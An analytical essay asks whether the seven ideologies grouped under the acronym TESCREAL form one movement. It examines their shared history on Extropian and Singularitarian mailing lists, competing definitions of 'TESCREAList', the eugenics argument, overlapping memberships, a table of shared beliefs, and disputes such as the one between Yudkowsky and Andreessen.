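# Is TESCREAL One Movement? The Seven Ideologies and Their Overlaps

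## The seven ideologies and the case for grouping them

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres introduced the term in 2023. They argue that the seven form a "bundle" of overlapping ideologies that drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. The people who use the term are mostly critics who think the bundle is dangerous, while those who object to the term often doubt that the ideologies form a bundle.

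Torres proposed the acronym for convenience while drafting a paper with Gebru on the ideas that had shaped AI research. At a live Truthdig event, *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres recalled that so many interlocking -isms had made the subject "sort of unmanageable". The acronym took the ideologies' initials in roughly the order they had appeared. Both used the word in public well before the paper came out, Gebru in social media posts and Torres in a thread and in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published on 15 June 2023. By that date the Financial Times, Business Insider and VentureBeat had used or looked into the term, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. The paper was published in the online journal First Monday in April 2024.

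In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's research institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), presents the paper as explaining how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. So the grouping began as part of an explanation of one industry's behaviour. The seven ideologies are not all the same sort of thing, but a list of causes can be sound even when its items differ in kind.

### What the seven are

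Transhumanism is the belief that people can and should use technology to remake their bodies and minds until they become posthuman, with capacities far beyond those of present humans. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, though Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of the First Monday paper, dates the movement to the late 1980s. Extropianism was its first organised form. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1988 around "extropy", an imagined opposite of entropy. They taught that intelligence and order could expand without limit if free individuals and free markets steered the future. The institute closed in 2006.

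Singularitarianism is the expectation of a Singularity, a period of extremely fast change caused by smarter-than-human intelligence, and the hope that it will carry humanity into a utopia. An Extropian named Mark Plus coined "singularitarian" in 1991, and Ray Kurzweil predicted a Singularity in 2045 in his 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*. Modern Cosmism, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out in *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010, holds that humans will merge with technology, spread to the stars and re-engineer the universe.

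Rationalism here means the outlook of the community around LessWrong, a website that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. It has little to do with the older philosophical doctrine about reason and experience. Rationalists hold that human thinking is full of biases that training can correct, with probability theory as a main tool, and many of them have concluded that AI is where clear thinking matters most. Effective Altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, using evidence and explicit calculation. The movement took organised form in Oxford in 2011, when the Centre for Effective Altruism formed around the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. It focused first on global poverty, but its career-advice arm now ranks work on AI safety and governance highest.

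Longtermism is the view, in MacAskill's words, that "positively influencing the longterm future is a key moral priority of our time". It became a worked-out position in the late 2010s, but Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, list defences going back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2003, and note that the recent ones all appeal in some way to the astronomical scale of the far future. In 2019 Hilary Greaves and MacAskill defended a much stronger version, which many people could reject while accepting MacAskill's definition. They argued that someone evaluating actions can often, in the first instance, ignore their effects over the next hundred or even thousand years. The journalist David Z. Morris quotes this passage with horror in *What is TESCREALism?*.

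Some of the seven terms name beliefs, while others name communities or movements. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan, a critic of the acronym, glosses five of them as beliefs or near-synonyms of beliefs but describes Rationalism and Effective Altruism as communities. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) reports that MacAskill similarly defines Effective Altruism as a research field and a social movement, and longtermism as a view. Some terms fit both categories. *Transhumanism*, an encyclopedia entry by the anthropologist Farman (2022), describes transhumanism as a social and intellectual movement too, and Extropianism had an institute as well as a doctrine.

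This inconsistency matters. A person can become a longtermist by reading a book, without meeting another longtermist, and can attend Effective Altruist meetings for years while rejecting half of what the speakers say. We can find out what Effective Altruists believe by asking them, but what longtermists believe depends partly on what the word "longtermist" means.

### Torres's four reasons

Torres gives four reasons for grouping the seven ideologies: they descend from Anglo-American eugenics, their communities overlap, they share a techno-utopian worldview, and they have had enormous influence on AI research.

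The argument from eugenics depends on transhumanism, which Torres calls the "backbone" of the bundle and regards as a form of eugenics itself. On this view, the later ideologies descend from eugenics through transhumanism. The argument from overlap is that the people who shaped one ideology often shaped several. Torres compares the result to suburban sprawl, a "conurbation of movements" with no clear borders between the towns. This comparison is more modest than the claim it accompanies in Truthdig, that the seven form "a single entity extended across time", because towns can run into each other and still have separate governments.

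Torres describes the shared worldview as a vision of radical abundance in which people re-engineer themselves, become immortal, colonise the universe and found a posthuman civilisation of trillions. On this view, superintelligent AGI is the most direct way to get there, which is why the worldview leads to AI laboratories.

The First Monday paper arranges the case somewhat differently. According to Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, it puts ancestry and present-day communities under one heading, recasts the utopian worldview as an eschatology (a doctrine of last things, with an apocalypse as well as a paradise), keeps influence, and adds discriminatory attitudes, above all a preoccupation with IQ. The claim that these attitudes pervade the community now needs evidence about living people. Historical links, such as Huxley's presidency of the British Eugenics Society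 from 1959 to 1962, cannot establish it.

Unlike the other three reasons for grouping the ideologies, influence leaves open whether they agree with each other. The evidence for influence is considerable. Globaia collects the paper's figures: more than $1.6 million from the investor Peter Thiel for Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, $30 million for OpenAI from the Effective Altruist funder Open Philanthropy, and $500 million for Anthropic from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies. Torres concedes that Microsoft and Google also want profit, but holds that the ideologies are just as integral to the story. Even if all of this is right, it shows only that people from several of these circles paid for AGI research. Rocket enthusiasts, Cold War strategists and science-fiction writers all helped the American space programme without sharing one ideology. A sect could also agree on all its doctrine and have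 no influence.

The influence of these ideas can show that a label for them is worth having. If they explain why companies spend billions on AGI, journalists and historians need some way to refer to them, and "TESCREAL" is shorter than the list. But a useful label need not cover all seven ideologies. If nearly all the money came from Rationalists and Effective Altruists, an acronym for those two would work just as well. Donors planning their giving together would be evidence of unity, regardless of how much they gave.

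### Three claims under one word

The other reasons are relevant to whether the seven ideologies belong together, but they support different conclusions, which writers on both sides tend to conflate.

The claim of a common history is that the seven ideologies share ancestors, founders and meeting places. Letters, mailing-list archives, lists of board members and citations could establish this. The arguments from eugenics and from overlapping communities are mostly arguments for this claim.

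One argument for grouping the seven ideologies is that they share core beliefs. The evidence would be founding texts or, better, surveys of adherents. The beliefs would also have to be distinctive, because one that is common outside the seven can't show that they belong together. Morris admires the First Monday paper but finds the connection it draws between eugenics and AI, as tools for the scientific improvement of humanity, "underexplored, and maybe strained", because an interest in progress seems to come naturally to human beings generally. Expansion through the universe, which Morris names as a shared focus of transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism, is a better candidate for a distinctive belief.

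The most ambitious claim is that adherents of the seven ideologies form one movement, with a shared identity and shared aims. Evidence for this would include people calling themselves by a common name, recognising each other as fellow members, and working through joint organisations towards an agreed goal. Andreessen's Twitter profile offers some support, but one man's use of a critic's term is weak evidence.

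People can share an intellectual history without sharing beliefs. Karl Marx and the Victorian free traders both built on David Ricardo's economics but disagreed about capitalism. Torres took part in what they call the TESCREAL movement for a decade before concluding that it was a "destructive and dangerous force", and they now oppose its ideologies.

Common beliefs also do not entail one movement. Brennan's example is Andreessen and Yudkowsky, both of whom Torres and Gebru count as TESCREALists. Yudkowsky expects AGI to kill everyone and wants research halted indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delay costs lives. Brennan grants that they share assumptions that would startle an outsider, such as that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. But Republicans and Democrats would also look alike to a medieval peasant, since both believe in elections and free speech,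 and they are still rival parties. Torres cites the same disagreement in support of the grouping, arguing that a TESCREAL worldview forms the backdrop to the entire debate between "doomers" and "accelerationists". Brennan and Torres largely agree on the facts. Both accounts suggest that these two men share beliefs, but neither gives a reason to think that people with opposite aims belong to one movement.

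Entailment is a strict standard. People who argued with each other for years on one mailing list probably influenced each other, and people who agree on much are more likely to found organisations together. A shared history therefore makes shared beliefs more likely, which in turn make a movement more likely. But each step needs its own evidence, and the vocabulary of the debate makes it easy to leave that evidence out.

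### Who counts as a TESCREAList

The word "TESCREAList" has had at least three definitions. Early in the Truthdig article, Torres applies it to someone who "endorses most or all of this bundle". Later in the article, Torres uses it for anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". Gebru and Torres settled on a third definition, which covers people who in their judgment hold, or appear to endorse, any or all of the seven.

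These definitions cover very different groups. Seven ideologies allow 127 combinations in which a person holds at least one. If "most" means four or more, 64 of those combinations meet the first definition. "More than one" admits 120, and "any or all" admits all 127. ("Or all" is redundant, since anyone who holds all seven already holds one.) These counts don't measure how many people hold each combination. Any two people who each hold four of the seven ideologies must share at least one, because four and four make more than seven. Under the looser definitions, two TESCREALists may share none. Under "any or all", for example, one may hold only transhumanism and the other only Effective Altruism. If Extropianism is a variety of transhumanism, as Torres says, every Extropian holds two of the ideologies and automatically meets the "more than one" definition.

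The second definition also replaces "endorses" with "linked to", and someone can be linked through an acquaintance or a job. Read literally, the definition would include Torres.

An Effective Altruist who gives a tenth of her salary to buy malaria nets and has never thought about space is a TESCREAList under the "any or all" definition, because she holds one of the seven ideologies. Torres writes that a vision of immortality and the colonisation of the universe is at the heart of TESCREALism. A reader who meets both statements will naturally assume that she believes in that vision and, if the next paragraph mentions "the TESCREAL movement", that she belongs to a group working to bring it about. Nobody has offered evidence for either conclusion. Brennan objects to this kind of inference, complaining that Torres treats everyone who believes one of the ideas as believing all the rest, when Effective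 Altruists commonly worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or Extropianism.

Torres allows that not every TESCREAList holds the most radical views in the community, and Gebru and Torres's First Monday paper, as Jaiswal reports, accepts that not everyone who wants to build AGI subscribes to these worldviews. The label clearly fits some individuals. Bostrom was active among the Extropians, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and helped to found longtermism, so he meets any definition that requires less than a majority, and arguably the strictest one. The label is harder to justify in borderline cases. In May 2023, as People of Color in Tech (2023) reported, Gebru tweeted that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle. Her grounds were that he had written about "rogue AI" and prominently cited people like Bostrom,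 but a person can do both without holding any of the seven ideologies.

Later usage has mostly moved towards the singular. Torres, in *TESCREAL*, a reference entry written after the First Monday paper, calls it a "movement" that dates back to the early 1990s. In October 2026 the Reactionary Politics Research Network introduced Wallens's *Red Lines* (2026) as an examination of the TESCREAL "ideology", and Sammons (2026), in *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith*, described it to Catholic readers as a movement that amounts to a new religion. *Whose Safety?* (2026), an academic paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, keeps the plural "ideologies" but attributes a shared fantasy of creating superintelligence to most of the bundle's proponents. Even an accurate account of how the seven ideologies are historically related could not confirm that so many people want this.

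## Common origins, people and meeting places

The claim of a common history is strongest for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism and Rationalism, whose members left mailing-list archives and memoirs. People interested in life extension, space colonies or cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) already had their own organisations in the 1970s and 1980s. But Bostrom (2005) recalls in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that these groups were often isolated and had no unified worldview.

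### From a magazine to LessWrong

More and Morrow's magazine, *Extropy*, began to connect them. Goertzel (2000) reports in *The Extropian Creed* that the first issue came out in August or September 1988 with 50 copies. An email list followed in 1991, a conference in 1994 and a website in 1996. Bostrom dates the Extropy Institute to 1992, so the 1988 date in Gebru and Torres's paper is probably the magazine's.

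Bostrom thinks the Extropians list was perhaps the most important thing the institute ran, and says that many people first met transhumanist views there in the mid-1990s. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which introduces a searchable archive, names Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil among the notable members, along with the economist Robin Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks. Membership of the list is therefore weak evidence of what someone believed. Bostrom makes a similar point when he writes that the list and the conferences attracted people who "were not necessarily joiners". The list served Extropianism, and Goertzel describes the vast majority of Extropians at the time as radical libertarians who wanted to abolish all or nearly all government.

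The archive is missing the list's early years, when the list was open only to paying members, who were not allowed to copy messages to outsiders. In June 1999, Yudkowsky learned from another subscriber that nobody had archived those years, and he compared the loss to the burning of a library (Yudkowsky 1999). So we can read the arguments of the late 1990s, but we depend on people's memories for the list's beginnings.

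Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. They wanted an organisation for transhumanists of every political persuasion, and a more academically respectable transhumanism without the "cultishness" critics had seen in earlier gatherings. The association was partly a move away from the Extropians, but some of them helped with it. Bostrom wrote its Transhumanist FAQ with comments from more than fifty people, and More and Anders Sandberg, a regular on the Extropians list, contributed major parts or ideas.

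In April 1999 Yudkowsky (1999) announced a Singularitarian mailing list and called the Extropians list "as much as anything, the original parent of this list". The new list was a response to complaints that the Extropians rarely discussed what to do now, lacked the resources to do anything, and wrote too many poor messages. It excluded philosophy, ethics and the question of whether a given future was desirable, and Yudkowsky referred anyone who wanted to discuss them to the Extropians. Applicants could name known Singularitarians or Extropians as referees. Yudkowsky was also willing to relax the requirement that members be dedicated for "any random millionaire" who might be interested, which is another reason not to assume that everyone on a membership list was a believer. Goertzel says that discussions on this list led to the Singularity Institute. *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky's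 strategy document, dates the institute's start to July 2000.

Most accounts of the step from there to Rationalism come from people who took it. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by someone who joined the Extropians list in the late 1990s, describes how another of Yudkowsky's lists, SL4, split off from that one to discuss the most shocking future technologies. Its members argued about whether AGI would be safe by default. Many became convinced that it would not be, and that they reasoned too badly to help. Yudkowsky turned to probability theory and the psychology of bias. In 2006 he and Hanson began writing on a blog called Overcoming Bias, where they also held a long debate, later published as a book, about how quickly an AI might improve itself. LessWrong followed in 2009. The memoir's dates are admittedly hazy, but its order of events fits the other records. If the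 account is right, Rationalism owes singularitarianism part of its purpose as well as a few shared members, because its founders taught people to think partly to get help with AI.

The content of the old messages also supports this. *A double feature on the extropians*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes constant surprise at how much of the modern discussion of AI and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential) was already in the archive.

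Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Globaia lists the institute under transhumanism and longtermism. It lists the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, under singularitarianism, Rationalism and longtermism. Between them, these two small organisations appear under four of the seven labels.

### What Bostrom and Yudkowsky called themselves

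The best evidence for continuity is that Bostrom or Yudkowsky was involved in most of these venues. But their own words show that they didn't treat the labels as interchangeable.

Yudkowsky distanced himself from Extropianism early. In February 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) described the Extropians as "a distinct culture" with its own art and terminology. He valued them for bringing publicity and recruits to the Singularity, but had left their mailing list because there were "more efficient paths" for someone willing to devote a whole life to the goal. He was posting there again by the next year. He embraced the label "Singularitarian". In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote as one of "We, the Singularitarians" and redefined the word from someone who advocates the idea that technology will cause a Singularity to someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is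 desirable and works to bring it about. He also addressed readers who had come to the idea "without stopping off at transhumanism along the way".

Others on the list cared about these distinctions too. In December 2001 a subscriber, Robert Bradbury, objected to being called a singularitarian and wrote "I am an extropian". He thought singularitarians valued accelerating change without caring what it destroyed. Yudkowsky (2001) replied that he had never heard that definition, and that singularitarians were united by the belief that they should be doing something about the Singularity, whatever they planned to do afterwards.

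A month later James Hughes, writing about the politics of transhumanism, treated the Singularity as an Extropian belief. Yudkowsky (2002) objected that its supporters were "an entirely separate subsector of transhumanism" and named Goertzel as one of them. He meant separate from Extropianism, and still counted himself a transhumanist. In a message the next day, Yudkowsky (2002) repeated an explanation from 1999 that transhumanists are "just ordinary mortals" who want to create transhumanity and share it with everyone. In *Singularitarian FAQ*, Worley likewise assumed that readers already knew transhumanist ideas and suggested that they read the Transhumanist FAQ first. Other people were less careful with the labels. Goertzel had called Yudkowsky "one of the more interesting young Extropians" in 2000, two years after Yudkowsky wrote about the Extropians as a culture he had left.

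Bostrom used the label "transhumanism". He was writing to the Extropians list in 1996, but in his 2005 history he described Extropianism as More's "own distinctive brand" of transhumanism and wrote that transhumanists disagree about whether a Singularity is likely. Although he was one of transhumanism's main organisers, he called it "a loosely defined movement" in *Transhumanist Values* (2003).

For the later labels, we rely more on other people's descriptions. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, which makes him a Rationalist on any reasonable reading. The Taipei Times (2023) calls him a "longtermist ideologue", and Globaia credits Bostrom with co-founding longtermism and with great influence among Effective Altruists. These descriptions may well be fair, but neither man applied them to himself in the documents of 1996 to 2005, when the terms "Effective Altruism" and "longtermism" were not yet in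 use. Their records can establish that ideas passed from one community to the next, but not that each community adopted all of the previous one's beliefs.

### The route through global poverty

Some writers trace Effective Altruism back to the Extropians. Evans (2022), in *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1*, calls the arrival of a teenage prodigy on their mailing list the "odd seed" that led to today's Effective Altruism. Truthdig makes the milder claim that Effective Altruism is what happens when Rationalists turn to ethics.

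This leaves out the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in the 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. Singer held that distance makes no moral difference, so people in rich countries should also give up luxuries to save lives abroad. If this is right, it is important to know which charities save the most lives for the money. Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can on this reasoning in 2009, asking members to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities.

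None of those steps requires a view about posthumans or AI, and Singer had published the argument sixteen years before the first issue of *Extropy*. Giving What We Can started in the same year as LessWrong, so it is unlikely to have been something LessWrong's members turned to later. The memoir from the Extropians list is consistent with this. Its author had spent years among the Rationalists before hearing about Effective Altruism, which "didn't really seem like it was for me". That changed only after Effective Altruism "started to eat AI safety".

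Effective Altruism seems to have merged with the Extropians' descendants rather than grown out of them. Ord and MacAskill worked at the same university as Bostrom's institute, and Effective Altruists later shifted money and careers towards AI. But a donor could join in 2010 through Singer's work without taking any ideas from the Extropians, and the acronym doesn't reflect this route.

### How much the memberships overlap

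Torres also makes claims about overlap that vary in strength. One is that "all" Extropians were transhumanists, which is true by definition and so not very informative. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, states that "Extropianism is a transhumanist philosophy", and he had already described it as a "rational transhumanism" to The Observer (1995). Not all transhumanists were Extropians, however, and the World Transhumanist Association existed partly for those who were not. Torres's claim also doesn't establish what the list's subscribers believed. Hanson (1998), thinking aloud on the list, defined transhumanism as the idea that technology will probably change the world so much within a few centuries that many of our descendants will no longer be "human" in many ways. Someone could accept this forecast while dreading the outcome.

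The claim that "many" Rationalists are Effective Altruists is empirical and very likely true. But "many" could mean a tenth or nine tenths of them, and the claim gives no information about how many Effective Altruists are Rationalists.

Torres also says that longtermism was "founded by" people from the earlier communities. This is well supported for Effective Altruism, because MacAskill, Ord and Greaves did much of the philosophical work. It also holds for transhumanism, since the Taipei Times traces longtermism to Bostrom's work on existential risk and transhumanism in the 1990s and 2000s. A Rationalist founder is harder to name, though Yudkowsky's arguments about AI influenced many longtermists. This is a strong claim about origins, but the founders were a handful of people, so it doesn't show that the communities had many members in common.

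As an invented example, suppose there are 10,000 Effective Altruists and 1,500 Rationalists, and 900 people are both. Those 900 are 60% of Rationalists but only 9% of Effective Altruists. They are about 8.5% of the two groups combined, which have 10,600 members when each person is counted once. A journalist who spent a month among the Rationalists would think the two groups were nearly the same, while one who spent it among Effective Altruists might hardly meet a Rationalist, and both would be reporting accurately what they saw. The percentages would stay the same even if all the founders were among the 900.

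Surveys could replace these invented numbers with real ones. The LessWrong and Effective Altruism communities both survey themselves, but their respondents are volunteers, and each survey can be used to estimate only one of the two percentages. Asking LessWrong readers whether they are Effective Altruists gives the equivalent of the 60%, while the equivalent of the 9% requires asking Effective Altruists about Rationalism. Wording also affects the result, since more people will say yes to "Do you read LessWrong?" than to "Do you consider yourself a Rationalist?" No published survey appears to cover all seven ideologies. Running one now would be difficult because the Extropy Institute has closed and has no members to sample. According to doc.surf, its board declared its mission "essentially completed" when it closed.

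### The argument from eugenics

The argument from eugenics goes back further than any mailing list. Spelled out, it has roughly these steps:

1. Julian Huxley was a leading eugenicist, and his transhumanism continued his eugenics.
2. Modern transhumanism descends from Huxley's.
3. Modern transhumanism is itself a form of eugenics.
4. The rest of the bundle descends from transhumanism, and so from eugenics.

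Huxley had been a eugenicist for years by 1957. Gebru and Torres quote a passage from his essay of that year, in which he wrote that the human species can "transcend itself" as a whole and proposed the name "transhumanism" for this belief. Bostrom quotes the same passage but dates it to a 1927 book. Both dates are before Huxley became president of the British Eugenics Society.

Huxley's connection with the modern movement is weaker. Bostrom says Huxley seems to have been the first to use the word "transhumanism", but credits More with the first definition of it "in its modern sense". Bostrom traces the ideas to the Enlightenment, cryonics and science fiction. As an organiser of the movement, he has good reason to prefer the Enlightenment to eugenics as its ancestor. But his own history contains better support for Torres than Huxley does. Bostrom says that a 1923 essay by the biochemist J.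 B. S. Haldane "set off a chain reaction" of writing about the future. In it, Haldane looked forward to using genetics to make people taller, healthier and smarter.

Whether modern transhumanism is eugenics depends on the definition. Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of their account, the first began with Francis Galton and declined in the 1970s. Its supporters wanted to improve the human stock over generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The second emerged in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation. Globaia adds that in the second wave individuals choose the improvements instead of having the state impose them. If "eugenics" covers any attempt to improve human traits, then transhumanism is eugenics, whatever its connection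 to Huxley. If the word implies coercion or a ranking of races, anyone making the charge has to show that transhumanists want those things.

Yudkowsky denied the link to eugenics in his 2002 message. He contrasted eugenics with "shareable technological augmentation", and argued that the Nazis wanted to restore an imagined past ideal whereas transhumanists want to create something new. The second argument is a poor answer to Torres, who writes about Anglo-American eugenics, because Galton's followers also hoped to produce better people than had existed before. The point about sharing is better, because sterilising people is very different from offering them a treatment.

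The final step, which extends the argument to the rest of the bundle, depends on the history of the venues. It is plausible for singularitarianism and Rationalism, but it fails for the part of Effective Altruism that came from Singer.

Even if every step were sound, ancestry would not establish what transhumanists believe now. Galton helped invent modern statistics partly to study heredity, but hospitals now calculate correlations without practising eugenics.

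Torres replies that the attitudes persisted along with the ideas. Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* (2023) begins with Bostrom's 1996 message to the Extropians list, in which he asserted that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Bostrom apologised in 2023 and called the slur repulsive, but left it to others to debate whether genes contribute to differences between groups. Torres infers from what he declined to say that he probably still holds the view. Bostrom's writings from 2002 and 2017 are stronger evidence that the attitudes persisted. In 2002 he listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, as a type of existential risk. In 2017 he and Sandberg wrote again that IQ and fertility are negatively correlated in many modern societies. Globaia, drawing on the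 former Effective Altruist Carla Cremer, describes a scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested on people in its community, which deducted points for an IQ below 120.

On the other side, Torres quotes Bostrom's statement in *Transhumanist Values* that racism is unacceptable, and the Transhumanist FAQ's rejection of the "racialist and classist assumptions" behind the old eugenics programmes. Official statements like these are weak evidence of what people say in private, but they show that readers can find grounds in the movement's own texts for rejecting the views in the 1996 message.

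The reply improves on the argument from ancestry because it concerns what people wrote and did within living memory. It also makes the ancestry unnecessary, since if an Effective Altruist organisation scored people by IQ, that would be just as objectionable even if Huxley had never written anything. But the examples can't show how common the attitudes are, because nearly all of them come from a dozen or so prominent writers and one organisation's trial. Someone who pledged a tenth of her income after reading Singer may never have heard of those writers or the trial.

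## Shared beliefs and real disagreements

Former members of the same mailing list can believe quite different things, so the claim of common beliefs has to be tested separately. Five beliefs recur in writing about the bundle, and the table compares them across every ideology except cosmism. "Required" means that nobody can reject the belief and still hold the ideology. "Common" means that many prominent adherents hold it, but others reject it and remain adherents. "Optional" means that the main texts leave the question open and adherents don't lean strongly either way. "Soon" means within the lifetime of people now alive.

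| Belief | Transhumanism | Extropianism | Singularitarianism | Rationalism | Effective Altruism | Longtermism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posthuman futures are desirable | Required | Required | Common | Common | Optional | Common |
| Superhuman AI is coming soon | Optional | Common | Required | Common | Common | Common |
| Humanity should settle space | Common | Required | Common | Common | Optional | Common |
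| The far future carries great moral weight | Optional | Optional | Common | Common | Common | Required |
| Careful reasoning can overrule moral intuition | Common | Common | Optional | Common | Required | Common |

The "common" cells are rough judgments based on what prominent adherents have written, because no survey covers all of these communities. Several other cells are open to dispute.

To be a transhumanist or an Extropian, a person has to want a posthuman future. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More (2013) admits that transhumanists have come to hold differing perspectives but finds a large degree of agreement among their definitions. Extropian doctrine also includes expansion into space. Early versions of More's Extropian Principles began with "Boundless Expansion", which included expanding into the universe, and Brennan defines Extropianism as the belief that we should settle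 space and create posthuman minds.

Singularitarianism is harder to classify. Yudkowsky's Singularitarian Principles of 2000 asked people to work towards greater-than-human intelligence, which could mean building a machine rather than enhancing humans. The text is also an awkward source to rely on, because Yudkowsky later called everything he had written in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of the Singularity, said in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* that it was "not at all a sure thing", though he thought it the most likely non-catastrophic future. If Vinge counts as a singularitarian, it is too strong to call the belief that superhuman AI is coming soon "required".

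Longtermism does not depend on AI or space settlement. If humanity stays on Earth for another million years, with 100 million births a year (somewhat fewer than now), 100 trillion people will be born, about 12,000 times as many as are alive today. Some people who care about the far future also oppose settling space. *Against TESCREALISM*, by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, gives the example of Brian Tomasik, who mainly wants to prevent extreme suffering and is very opposed to both space colonisation and digital consciousness. MacAskill's definition of longtermism covers both people who want to keep the future from filling with suffering and people who want to fill it with happy people. Belief in a Singularity is also open to debate in longtermist circles. The Global Priorities Institute, the Oxford centre that Greaves once directed, publicised the philosopher David Thorstad's "Against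 the singularity hypothesis", which Harris summarises, as a working paper.

Effective Altruists have to let reasoning overrule intuition at least to some extent. Most people feel more for a child drowning nearby than for one dying of malaria abroad, and anyone who gives for Singer's reasons overrides that feeling. Effective Altruists disagree about how much further to go. Brennan says that Rationalists and Effective Altruists talk of "getting off the crazy train" when they stop following an argument because its conclusions have become too strange. They struggle, she says, to find a principled place to stop. Some accept the arguments about AI risk but deny that a universe with more, worse-off people could be better than one with fewer, better-off people.

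No belief in the table is required by all six ideologies, or even by more than two. The only two that share a requirement are transhumanism and Extropianism, which is a variety of transhumanism. But each of the five beliefs is at least common in four or more of the six ideologies, which is much more agreement than we would expect from unrelated philosophies.

Each belief may have majority support even if most adherents don't hold the whole set. If 60% of a community accepted each of the five beliefs, and the beliefs were independent, only about 8% would accept all five. The beliefs are surely correlated, so the real share would be higher, but it could not exceed 60%.

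Not all of the beliefs are distinctive, either. Brennan suspects that Torres's complaints about repugnant thought experiments are really about analytic moral philosophy, where people often argue against intuition. Worry about advanced AI has also spread well beyond these communities. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) describes a UN Security Council meeting on recent AI incidents where he and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic gave very similar speeches. The beliefs in posthuman futures and settling space are still unusual, but they are the two that Effective Altruists can most easily do without.

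### Four disagreements

The quarrel between Yudkowsky and Andreessen became more bitter in 2026. In April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that the man charged with the attack had cited Yudkowsky as an influence. Yudkowsky condemned the attack, said that "only law can prevent extinction", and partly blamed those who want AI to go faster. Andreessen wrote that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were responsible for their followers' violence, and attached a photograph of Charles Manson.

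Others who want faster AI development have formed a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. It gained ground in 2023, partly as a parody of Effective Altruism. Its supporters want AI development to be rapid and unregulated, and Guillaume Verdon, one of its leading figures, argues that failing to accelerate is the real existential risk. An early e/acc website professed "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure". E/acc is not one of the seven ideologies, but Torres counts it as part of the bundle. Although it shares much of their vocabulary and some of their hopes, e/acc formed to oppose Effective Altruism, so it is poor evidence that the two are one movement.

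Extropians and left-wing transhumanists disagree about the role of government. The early Extropian Principles included "Spontaneous Order", the idea that free people organise themselves better than a central authority can. James Hughes, a sociologist who helped lead the World Transhumanist Association, argued in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg* that democratic governments should regulate enhancement technologies for safety and make them available to everyone. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* lists "crypto-libertarianism" as part of the worldview that members of the early mailing list developed together, but Hughes is a transhumanist who does not share it. Max More himself replaced "Spontaneous Order" with "Open Society" in the 1998 version of his principles. This disagreement counts against the idea that transhumanists have one political programme.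 It is weaker evidence against a single transhumanist movement, because many movements have a left and a right wing, and the association accepted members from both.

Effective Altruists who work on global poverty share organisations with longtermists but compete with them for money. If Greaves and MacAskill's strong longtermism is right, a donor should usually pass over malaria nets and fund something that improves the next million years. Some Effective Altruists doubt that anyone can predict effects so far ahead, and others deny that we owe anything to people who may never exist. Singer warned in 2021 that focusing on existential risk could make present suffering seem almost insignificant and could justify almost anything that helped humanity survive.

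In practice, the two sides often cooperate. Brennan notes that large funders such as Open Philanthropy take a "portfolio" approach and support both kinds of work, partly because the best opportunities in any one field run out. Some people who work on preventing engineered pandemics also give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets. Gleiberman, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, argues less charitably that longtermism is a name for transhumanist ideas that people embedded in Effective Altruism, shifting the emphasis from optimism to safety while still advocating for the technologies. Showing that they did this deliberately would take evidence of their intentions. But even if Gleiberman is right, Effective Altruism existed separately before transhumanist ideas entered it. Effective Altruism looks like a single movement whose members disagree about the far future, whereas Yudkowsky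 and Andreessen hold some of the same assumptions about the future but belong to different movements.

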